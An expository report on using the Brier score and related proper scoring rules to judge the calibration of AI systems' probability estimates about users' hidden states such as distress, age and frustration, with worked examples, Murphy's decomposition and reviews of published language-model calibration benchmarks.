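# The Brier score and the calibration of AI systems' probability claims about what people feel, know and intend

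## Probability claims about what a user feels, knows or intends

A chatbot has to guess things its user has not stated, such as whether they are upset, what they already know and what they intend to do with the answer. Some systems attach a probability to the guess, for example "there is a 70% chance this user is distressed". This raises the question of what would show that 70% was the right number.

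A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it assigns a given probability, about that share turn out true. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A single dry day doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. The usual scores for probabilities, above all the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome), also rely on a record of forecasts and outcomes. Such a record requires someone to observe each outcome, and nobody can observe a user's distress as directly as they can observe rain.

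In this report, a *hidden state* is a condition of a person, such as an emotion, belief or intention, that others can only infer. A *forecast* is a stated probability that something is or will be the case. It can be about a present fact that nobody has observed, as in "70% distressed right now". The *ground truth* is the actual fact the forecast is about. Scoring forecasts about hidden states usually requires a *proxy label*, such as a questionnaire answer or an annotator's verdict, that stands in for the ground truth. A *first-party label* comes from the person whose state is in question, and a *third-party label* comes from anyone else, human or machine.

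A proxy label can be badly wrong. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death by suicide of Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, in February 2025. According to her mother, neither her parents nor her closest friend knew how bad things were, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. She had been describing it to ChatGPT for months, in an exchange that runs to nearly 1,800 pages. If a researcher had asked the therapist for a label that winter, the therapist would presumably have answered "not suicidal", and a system that had put the probability that she was suicidal at 90% would have received a heavy penalty even though she was.

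### Four kinds of target

How much of the weather procedure survives depends on what the forecast is about.

| Kind of target | Example of a forecast | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable attribute | This user is under 18 | A birth certificate or other record |
| Future behaviour | This user will end the chat within five minutes | Waiting and watching |
| Reportable state | This user is frustrated with the last answer | Asking the user, who may decline, misjudge or lie |
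| State with no agreed test | This user's attachment to the chatbot is unhealthy | Nothing that all competent judges accept |

Future behaviour is easy to score if the forecaster can see it. According to figures OpenAI published in October 2026, reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the user paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. A forecast that a particular teenager would pause or leave could be scored five minutes after the reminder. OpenAI cannot tell from the chat log whether the teenager left because they were tired, bored or annoyed by the reminder. It also does not see most of what a user does after closing the window.

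Where a claim falls in the table depends on its wording. "This user is distressed" could mean that the user would say so if asked, which makes it a reportable state. It could also mean that the user is suffering enough to need help, and there may be no agreed test for that. A company could instead forecast that "this user will open the helpline link", which is future behaviour and can be scored. But many distressed people never open the link, so a good record on that forecast doesn't show that the system can judge distress.

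### Age, which someone can check

Age is the clearest example of a checkable attribute in a large deployed system. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. Apart from the stated age, which a teenager can make up, these signals are all behavioural, and a model that estimates distress would have to rely on similar ones. Unlike distress, though, age can be checked afterwards. An adult placed in the teen version can verify their age by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification firm.

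The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, repeated the figure without qualification. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* said the rate was 12% "at times" and also cited an estimate of 100 million under-age users a week. If the rate held for all of them, the system would classify about 12 million minors as adults.

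The 12% figure is possible only because age can be checked. Someone takes a set of accounts whose owners' ages they already know and counts how many of the minors the model called adults. To calculate how often the system took distressed users for calm ones, they would first have to know which users were distressed.

However, the 12% figure covers only minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults complained of the opposite mistake. OpenAI can trade one error for the other by moving its cut-off, so neither rate means much alone. The selfie checks will not supply a fair sample either, because it is mostly misplaced adults who have a reason to ask for one. More importantly, 12% is an error rate for yes-or-no decisions, so it does not measure calibration. With the cut-off at 50%, a model that gives a certain minor a 51% chance of being under 18 gets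 the same credit as a model that gives the same minor 99%, because both make the same decision.

Researchers can also script a user's age so that the correct answer is known. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes an audit of five consumer chatbots in which software played users of scripted ages and repeatedly asked the chatbot to guess how old they were. When a scripted child stated an age, a birthday or a school grade, the chatbots put the user under 13 in 93% to 99% of guesses. When the child gave only indirect hints, such as a simple sum or a favourite cartoon, they did so 19% of the time after one hint and 42% after six. For scripted eleven-year-olds, the rates were 3% and 7%. These low rates probably understate what the underlying models could infer, because a refusal to guess counted as a miss and the chatbots readily offered an estimate after only 46% of the children's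 indirect hints.

A scripted age makes an age forecast hard to score. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* covered an October 2026 test by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit. Over a week, its testers sent 982 prompts full of teenage signals from accounts registered to adults, and in some of them they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged those ages in its replies but did not switch the accounts to the teen version. The protections plainly failed to switch on, but the test is less clear evidence that the forecast was wrong, because the testers were presumably adults and a model that weighs account history and hours of use may have been right about them.

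### Signs in text and states of people

A company can count messages that suggest a user is suicidal, but no document records whether the user actually is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. It estimated that around 0.15% have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that around 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

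These are counts of users whose messages contain certain signs, as detected by OpenAI's own methods, not counts of people who are psychotic or suicidal. They leave out a user who is in danger but asks only for help with a spreadsheet, and may well include a novelist writing a character's suicide note. The definitions also differ within the post, since the weekly figure for suicide covers explicit indicators, while the per-message figure (0.05%) also covers implicit ones.

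Later accounts tend to omit this. The Australian Psychological Society reported the numbers under a headline about one million users in mental distress. In August 2026, NPR multiplied the 0.15% by 900 million weekly users and got over 1.35 million people "expressing suicidal plans or intent" every week. It cautioned that the user count might be off, but the 0.15% was the less certain of the two factors.

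OpenAI had warned that, because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. It expected that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods developed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) wrote something that fits the definition, and the software catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the other users, it adds about 500 people and the reported share becomes 0.20%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the share becomes 0.25%. Both versions of the software classify more than 99.8% of users correctly, but the second version's figure is a quarter larger. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish the false-positive rate.

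Each of these figures estimates a *base rate*, the share of all cases in which a state or event is present. They are not forecasts about individuals, but they do constrain such forecasts. If a system is calibrated, its probabilities averaged over all users must equal the share of users for whom the claim is true. With a true share of 0.15%, a calibrated system can assign 70% to at most about one user in 470. A system that assigns 70% to one user in fifty is miscalibrated. If the base rate is sound, an auditor could establish this without knowing whether the claim is true of any particular user.

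Newer figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week of December 2025. About one in 300 contained markers of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and 0.076% showed severe "reality distortion potential", for instance because the assistant had confirmed a delusion. The researchers wanted to know whether conversations pull people away from accurate beliefs and from their own values. But a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, and there is no agreed test for them, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

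They checked their machine-generated third-party labels against human ratings, and more than 95% fell within one level. On a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), that is a loose standard, especially for the rare top level, because a model that called every severe case moderate would still pass.

The two companies' rates of emotional attachment can't be compared directly, because OpenAI counted users over a week and Anthropic counted conversations. The Decoder gives the rate in Anthropic's study as one in 1,200, and OpenAI's 0.15% is about one in 670. Someone who shows attachment in ten conversations in a week would add ten to Anthropic's count but only one to OpenAI's.

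OpenAI's later publications have mostly measured something other than prevalence. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new evaluation methods and gave no new prevalence estimate. In October, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company said that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during simulated conversations about self-harm. That figure measures the models' replies, and a chatbot can answer a frightening message well without anyone finding out what the writer felt.

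### Why anyone wants a probability

A probability is more useful to a company than a yes-or-no answer from its software, because the company wants to use the answer for several purposes, and a mistake is much more serious for some of them than for others.

Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude conversations that brings up a banner with helpline contacts when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fictional scenarios about suicide. Reacting to fiction is tolerable because an unneeded banner takes only a second or two of a novelist's time. Moving an adult's account to the teen version of ChatGPT is more disruptive, but OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said the company would default to the under-18 version whenever it was not confident of someone's age. The same post said that OpenAI would notify parents when the system detects a teenager in acute distress and, in a rare emergency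 where it cannot reach them, might involve law enforcement. Since May 2026, adults have been able to opt in to having a friend alerted. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that trained staff review each case first, and quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

A little arithmetic shows how the cost of a mistake sets the threshold. Let *b* be the good an action does when the state is present, *c* the harm it does when the state is absent, and *p* the probability that it is present. Acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *b* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as

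*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a helpline banner does 50 units of good for someone in danger and 1 unit of harm to someone who is not, the threshold for showing it is a 1/51 probability of danger, or about 2%. If a police visit does 60 units of good in the first case and 40 units of harm in the second, its threshold is 40%. These units are made up, but no plausible choice would give both actions the same threshold, so a "yes" from the software without a probability is not enough to decide on both.

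A 70% forecast is above both thresholds. Suppose only 30% of the users with that forecast are in danger. Showing the banner is still the right decision for that group, but the police visits do more harm than good.

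## The Brier score and why it rewards honest probabilities

In the police-visit example, the harm came from stating a probability of 70% when it should have been 30%. To catch such errors, a company needs a score that improves as the stated probabilities get closer to the right ones, and that a forecaster cannot expect to improve by stating a probability it does not believe. The Brier score meets both requirements when someone can observe the outcome.

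For a yes-or-no question, let *r* be the reported probability, and let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty for one forecast is (*r* − *y*)², and the Brier score is the average penalty over *n* forecasts:

*B* = (1/*n*) × [(*r*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*r*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²]

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A 70% forecast that a user is distressed scores 0.3² = 0.09 if they are and 0.7² = 0.49 if they are not.

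The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for meteorologists who had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier observed that a forecaster who knows the grading formula often finds it easier to work out which forecast will earn a good grade than to predict the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and wanted a formula that would not reward it.

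The 1950 formula adds up the squared errors for all classes, however many there are. A 70% forecast of rain incurs one penalty for the 70% on rain and another for the 30% on no rain. With two classes these penalties are equal, so Brier's original score is exactly twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. Some recent papers keep the factor of two, including *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021). The doubling doesn't change which forecaster scores better, but readers comparing published numbers need to know which version each paper uses.

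### The proof

Suppose the claim has a chance *p* of being true. The penalty is then (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not contain *r*, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. Reporting *p* therefore gives a lower expected penalty than any other report.

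If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a user is distressed, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.2² + 0.21 = 0.25 if it exaggerates and reports 0.9. Exaggerating lowers the penalty by 0.08 when the user is distressed but raises it by 0.32 when they are not. The increase outweighs the reduction even though it has only a 30% chance of occurring.

*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) calls a score *proper* if a forecaster cannot expect to do better than by reporting its true belief, and *strictly proper* if it should expect to do worse with any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper. If *p* stands for the actual chance instead of the forecaster's belief, the same algebra shows that the most accurate forecast gets the best score on average, but it does not show that anyone's beliefs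 are accurate.

The incentive is weak when a forecast is already close to the true probability. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that being 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the score on average. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is often much larger, and it remains even when every forecast equals the true probability. For example, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated users who said they were either 20% or 80% sure of their suggestions. Even when the suggestions were correct at exactly those rates, the users' Brier score was 0.16. Hoessly treats an observed score of 0 as a likely sign of error, because it requires every forecast to be 0% or 100% and every one to be correct.

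### Absolute error and the logarithmic score

Squaring the error matters because the plain distance between *r* and *y*, though easier to explain, rewards exaggerated probabilities. The expected distance is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*), which is a straight line in *r*. The line slopes down if *p* is above one half, so the best report is 1, and it slopes up if *p* is below one half, so the best report is 0. A forecaster graded this way would get its best expected score by reporting 100% when the probability is 70%, and 0% for a user with a 40% chance of being in danger.

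The logarithmic score is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to a 1952 paper by Good. As a penalty, it is −ln *r* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *r*) if it is false. The table gives the expected penalties for a forecaster that believes the claim is 70% likely to be true.

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
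|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

The two proper scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. If a forecaster reports 99% and the claim is false, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2. A single false claim at 100% makes the average logarithmic score infinite.

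The choice between them can be related to the threshold for action, *t* = *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the units are scaled so that *b* + *c* = 1, the loss is *t* for a needless action and 1 − *t* for a missed case. Suppose many companies, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, all use the same forecast *r*. If the user is in danger, the companies with thresholds above *r* fail to act, and the average loss across all the companies is (1 − *r*)²/2. If the user is fine, the companies with thresholds below *r* act needlessly, and the average loss is *r*²/2. These losses are half the Brier penalties.

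So the Brier score measures the loss from a forecast's errors, averaged over all possible decision thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery present a more general result, due to Schervish, in which each proper score corresponds to a different weighting of the thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, while the logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is largest near 0 and 1. If a company's only decision is whether to show a helpline banner, with a threshold of about 2%, most of the Brier score comes from thresholds the company will never use.

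### What to compare a score with

A Brier score of 0.2 means little without a comparison. A forecaster that always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens. A better comparison is a forecaster that always states the base rate, *m*, and scores *m*(1 − *m*). This equals 0.25 when half the cases are positive and is lower otherwise. At a base rate of 10%, for instance, it is 0.09, so a system that scores 0.15 does better than a forecaster that always says 50% but worse than one that knows only how common the state is.

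The *Brier skill score* puts this comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − *B* / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that score the same as the base rate, and negative for worse ones. Sicilia and colleagues interpret it as the share of the variance in the outcomes that the forecasts explain. Brier's paper includes ten actual forecasts of rain, which score 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, which gives a skill score of about 0.55.

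Nobody knew in advance that it would rain three times. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that when the base rate comes from the same cases as the forecasts, the skill score is no longer proper, because the outcomes also change the number the score is divided by. The distortion becomes negligible in large samples. They also prove that no proper score that averages separate penalties, as the usual ones do, can give every uninformative constant forecast the same expected result, so "no skill" has no single value on the Brier scale.

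Scores for different states are hard to compare for the same reason. Hoessly simulated forecasts of smoking and of osteoporosis, using models fitted to American health survey data in which 26% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. Forecasts that gave the true probability of smoking typically scored 0.168, while forecasts of osteoporosis that were all 10 percentage points too high scored 0.064. A company that gets 0.17 for frustration and 0.06 for suicidal intent therefore cannot conclude that its system is better at judging suicidal intent.

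Beating the base rate is also different from being calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that if a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, its calibration error is zero even though correct and incorrect answers get identical numbers. The Brier score combines calibration and improvement over the base rate, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, describes the standard way to split the score into three terms that separate them.

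### Rare states

The states that worry companies most are rare, and a system can get an excellent Brier score on rare states even if it identifies no one who is in them. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The table compares four ways of forecasting whether a user is in this group, assuming for illustration that the figure is exact.

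| Forecasts for a million users, 1,500 of them in the group | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.001500 | −0.002 |
| 0.15% for everyone | 0.001498 | 0 |
| 50% for 1,500 users, half of them in the group; 0.075% for the rest | 0.001124 | 0.25 |
| 100% for the right 1,500 users, 0% for the rest | 0 | 1 |

The third system would be very valuable, since it narrows a million users down to 1,500 and finds half of the people it is meant to find. Yet its Brier score is only 0.0004 better than that of the system that always predicts 0%. All four systems' scores round to 0.00 at two decimal places. The skill score separates them, but it still rates predicting 0% for everyone as almost equal to predicting the base rate for everyone.

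Small samples make this worse. A random sample of 1,000 users has a 22% chance of containing nobody from the group, and then the system that always predicts 0% gets a perfect score. Testers can add more of the rare cases, but this changes the base rate and therefore the score. OpenAI tests its models' replies on conversations chosen for their difficulty and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The same warning would apply to a Brier score from such a set.

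Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should abandon the score because of how it treats small probabilities. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score (0.1) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125). Jewson finds this absurd, since the first forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten and the second is merely too high. Serafini and colleagues state the general rule that, for any event with a chance below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. In the example of suicidal users, a system that gives 0.4% for everyone would score worse than one that gives 0%. Jewson recommends a score based on the logarithm of the probability, which gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

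The Brier score is still proper here, because an honest 10% would score 0.09 and beat both of Jewson's forecasts. The objection is to how it ranks two wrong forecasts, which matters in practice because real systems are always somewhat wrong. Which forecast is worse depends on the decision. If a banner appears at a threshold of 2%, the 25% forecast correctly triggers it for someone with a 10% chance of being in danger, and the 0% forecast does not. If a police visit has a threshold of 40%, both forecasts correctly lead to no visit. So for a company that mostly takes minor precautions against rare dangers, Jewson is right that the Brier score is a poor way to choose between systems. With the logarithmic score, however, one mislabelled user can dominate the result.

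### Use on questions with known answers

Researchers now routinely use the Brier score to test language models' stated probabilities, mostly on questions with checkable answers. In *Blind Spots* (2026), for example, models estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before they attempt it. The score compares the average of five estimates with the results of repeated attempts.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions concern facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of them a current flagship, answered every question three times and stated the probability that their answer was right.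 Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% would expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

These scores are less comparable than they look, because each participant forecasts whether its own answers are correct and so has a different base rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. A constant forecast of 82.7% would have scored 0.143, so Gemini's skill was about 0.28. The volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly. The matching constant forecast would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's skill was about 0.50. Their Brier scores were nearly the same because the volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while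 Gemini was right more often. The volunteer's result is weak evidence about people in general, since it comes from one person on one set of questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, which uses real events instead. Its 300 questions come from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on sport, politics and other events. The questions all closed after 1 October 2025, so the five models tested could not have memorised the results. The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so always predicting 40% gives a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that, with 0.227 and a skill of 0.057. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, came last, and Nel concludes that enhanced reasoning made calibration worse.

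The published numbers suggest another explanation for much of that result. The prompt asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". It added that a model that was 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like a request for confidence in whichever answer the model gave. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If its numbers had all been probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. But 65.3% of its answers were right, so it must often have answered "no" with a high number.

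Nel's scoring still treated the number as the probability of "yes". When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90%, the event happened only 33.7% of the time, but the model's own answers were right 72.3% of the time. Reading the number as confidence in its own answer would cut the average penalty on these forecasts from about 0.61 to about 0.26. GPT-5.2 would still be overconfident, but far less so. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same mismatch.

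The proof that the Brier score is proper applies only to forecasts of *y*, the outcome used in the formula. In KalshiBench, *y* was whether the event happened, and a model that reported its honest confidence in something else was heavily penalized. With hidden states, the mismatch is harder to see, because a forecast may be about distress while *y* records whether the user ticked "yes" in a pop-up that asked about it. Suppose 70% of users who write in a certain way are distressed, but only 40% would tick "yes". A system that reports 70% for them has an expected score of 0.33, which it can improve to 0.24 by reporting 40%.

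## Reliability, resolution and uncertainty as parts of the score

Two systems can get the same Brier score for different reasons. One may give nearly the same percentage for every user but match how often users are frustrated, while the other separates frustrated users from contented ones but gives percentages that are too extreme. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms that show this difference. Reliability measures how far the percentages are from the observed frequencies, resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and uncertainty measures how uncertain the outcome was to begin with.

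Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20%, 50% or 80% to "the user is frustrated" in each of 100 conversations. Someone then asks each user whether they were frustrated, and for now we treat their answers as the ground truth.

| Forecast | Conversations | Users who said yes | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 33 | 33% |

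The penalties add up to 5 × 0.64 + 45 × 0.04 = 5.0 for the 20% forecasts, 20 × 0.25 = 5.0 for the 50% forecasts and 18 × 0.04 + 12 × 0.64 = 8.4 for the 80% forecasts. The total over the 100 forecasts is 18.4, so the Brier score is 0.184.

### Deriving the three terms

Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) gets the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same cases.

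| Forecasts for the three groups | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Issued: 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.184 |
| Recalibrated: 10%, 50%, 60% | 0.167 |
| Base rate: 33% for everyone | 0.2211 |

The recalibrated forecasts replace each percentage with the share of users in that group who said yes. Now write

*B*(issued) = [*B*(issued) − *B*(recalibrated)] − [*B*(base rate) − *B*(recalibrated)] + *B*(base rate).

This is true of any three numbers, because everything on the right cancels except *B*(issued). The brackets are Murphy's terms:

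- The *reliability term*, 0.184 − 0.167 = 0.017, is what the model loses by attaching the wrong percentages to its groups.
- The *resolution term*, 0.2211 − 0.167 = 0.0541, is what the grouping is worth, compared with knowing only the base rate, to someone who knows each group's actual rate.
- The *uncertainty term*, 0.2211, is the score of the base rate itself.

So the Brier score is reliability − resolution + uncertainty, or 0.017 − 0.0541 + 0.2211 = 0.184, which matches the direct sum.

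The usual formulas follow in one more step. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ of the *n* cases, let *r*ₖ be its forecast and *o*ₖ the share of its cases that are positive, and let *m* be the base rate. If every case in the group gets the same forecast *x*, the average penalty is (*x* − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ), by the same algebra that proves the score proper. The last part does not depend on *x*, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from another. That leaves

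reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*r*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*o*ₖ − *m*)²

uncertainty = *m*(1 − *m*).

For the frustration model, reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.017. More than two thirds of it comes from the 80% forecasts.

The name "reliability" is confusing, because a large reliability term means unreliable percentages. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" instead. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution equals the variance of the recalibrated forecasts. Resolution is zero if every group has the same rate, and its maximum is the uncertainty term, which it reaches if every group is all yes or all no. The skill score is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, which here is 0.17.

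The two faults need different repairs. The company can remove the 0.017 without understanding users any better, by reporting 10% whenever the model outputs 20%, and 60% whenever it outputs 80%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that this kind of statistical correction cannot improve resolution. According to *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), recalibration reduces only the reliability part of any proper score, and further improvement requires better data or a forecast that keeps more of the available information. A frustration model might need the user's earlier conversations, for instance.

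A simple rule might also achieve part of the resolution. Siegert argues that the base rate is often a poor benchmark and that a model should be compared with the forecast people would use without it. In an example with 27 years of European summer temperatures, scored with a relative of the Brier score for numerical quantities, the resolution term was 0.079 when the benchmark was the long-run distribution and 0.043 when it was a forecast based on the previous summer. A frustration model should probably have to beat a rule such as "frustrated if the user has just asked the same question again", and much of its 0.0541 resolution might disappear in that comparison.

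*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty to every strictly proper score and to outcomes with more than two categories. Each such score measures the distance between two forecasts as the extra penalty expected for reporting one when the other is true. For the Brier score, this distance is the squared difference. The reliability term is the average distance from the issued forecasts to the recalibrated ones, and the resolution term is the average distance from the base rate to the recalibrated ones.

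With the logarithmic score, the frustration model gets 0.050 − 0.131 + 0.634 = 0.553. The 20% forecasts account for 37% of the reliability term, up from 29%, because the logarithmic score penalizes errors more heavily when the forecast is near zero.

Bröcker also proves that resolution tracks information in a fairly strong sense. If one forecaster could statistically imitate another's forecasts by adding random noise to its own, it has at least as much resolution as the other under any strictly proper score.

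### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows two of the terms as distances. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the share of cases that turned out positive. The frustration model's points are at 20% across and 10% up, 50% across and 50% up, and 80% across and 60% up. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration, and a horizontal line at 33% marks the base rate.

The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases. The resolution term is the same average for distances to the horizontal line, which marks the base rate. The 20% point is 10 percentage points from the diagonal and 23 from the horizontal line, so those forecasts are much better than stating the base rate. The 80% point is 20 from the diagonal and 27 from the horizontal line, so those forecasts are also better than stating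 the base rate, but by less.

The diagram also shows the direction of the errors, which is lost when they are squared. No point is above the diagonal, so the model never underestimates the probability of frustration. Its average forecast is 44%, while the base rate is 33%. Subtracting 11 points from every forecast would cut the reliability term from 0.017 to 0.0049. Most of the miscalibration therefore comes from a general tendency to overestimate that probability, and relatively little comes from spreading the forecasts too widely.

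### A low Brier score is not good calibration

Miscalibration raises the Brier score, but it is often wrong to infer good calibration from a low score. Researchers often describe the score as a measure of calibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls it "the foundational calibration measure", though it immediately mentions Murphy's split. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as its example of a calibration metric. Four forecasters of the same 100 conversations show why a low score can mislead.

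| Forecasts for the three groups | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.221 |
| 0%, 50%, 100% | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.220 |
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.184 |
| 10%, 50%, 60% | 0 | 0.054 | 0.167 |

The forecaster that gives every user a 33% probability of being frustrated is perfectly calibrated and has the worst Brier score in the table. The one that gives probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100% has practically the same score, although 40% of the users it put at 100% were not frustrated. A company could fix this overconfident forecaster with a lookup table, but it could not fix the first one, which doesn't distinguish between users.

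When two forecasters judge the same cases, the uncertainty term is the same for both. Merkle and Hartman point out that if the two forecasters' Brier scores are also equal, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution.

The mistake is worse for rare states, where almost any low forecast gets a low score. If 0.15% of users are in danger and a system assigns a 3% probability to everyone, its Brier score is 0.0023, which looks very good even though the forecasts are twenty times too high.

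Hoessly calls it a common misconception that a low Brier score indicates good calibration, and tests the belief by simulation. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster was always 10 percentage points too high, while another was 10 points too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, against 0.166 for forecasts that matched the true probabilities. But the random errors barely affect calibration. When that forecaster gives 50%, the true probability is equally often 40% or 60%, so half the cases turn out positive. The extra 0.01 comes from miscalibration for the forecaster that is always too high, but from lost resolution for the random one, except near 0% and 100%.

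Calibration can get worse as forecasts get closer to the truth. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) contains an example that is easy to adapt to users. If half of a group of users are frustrated, a forecaster that assigns a 50% probability of frustration to everyone is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. If it improves to assigning 75% to every frustrated user and 25% to everyone else, its score falls to 0.0625, but it is now miscalibrated, because all the users it assigns 75% are frustrated. If it improves further, to 100% and 0%, it is calibrated again.

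### Language models rating their own work

The two terms diverged sharply in a study of language models' self-assessments. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 38 kinds of task, from coding to emotion recognition. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and effort spent. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, reversed the effort scale so that low effort predicted success, and treated the results as probabilities that the answer was correct.

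The table gives averages over the twelve models.

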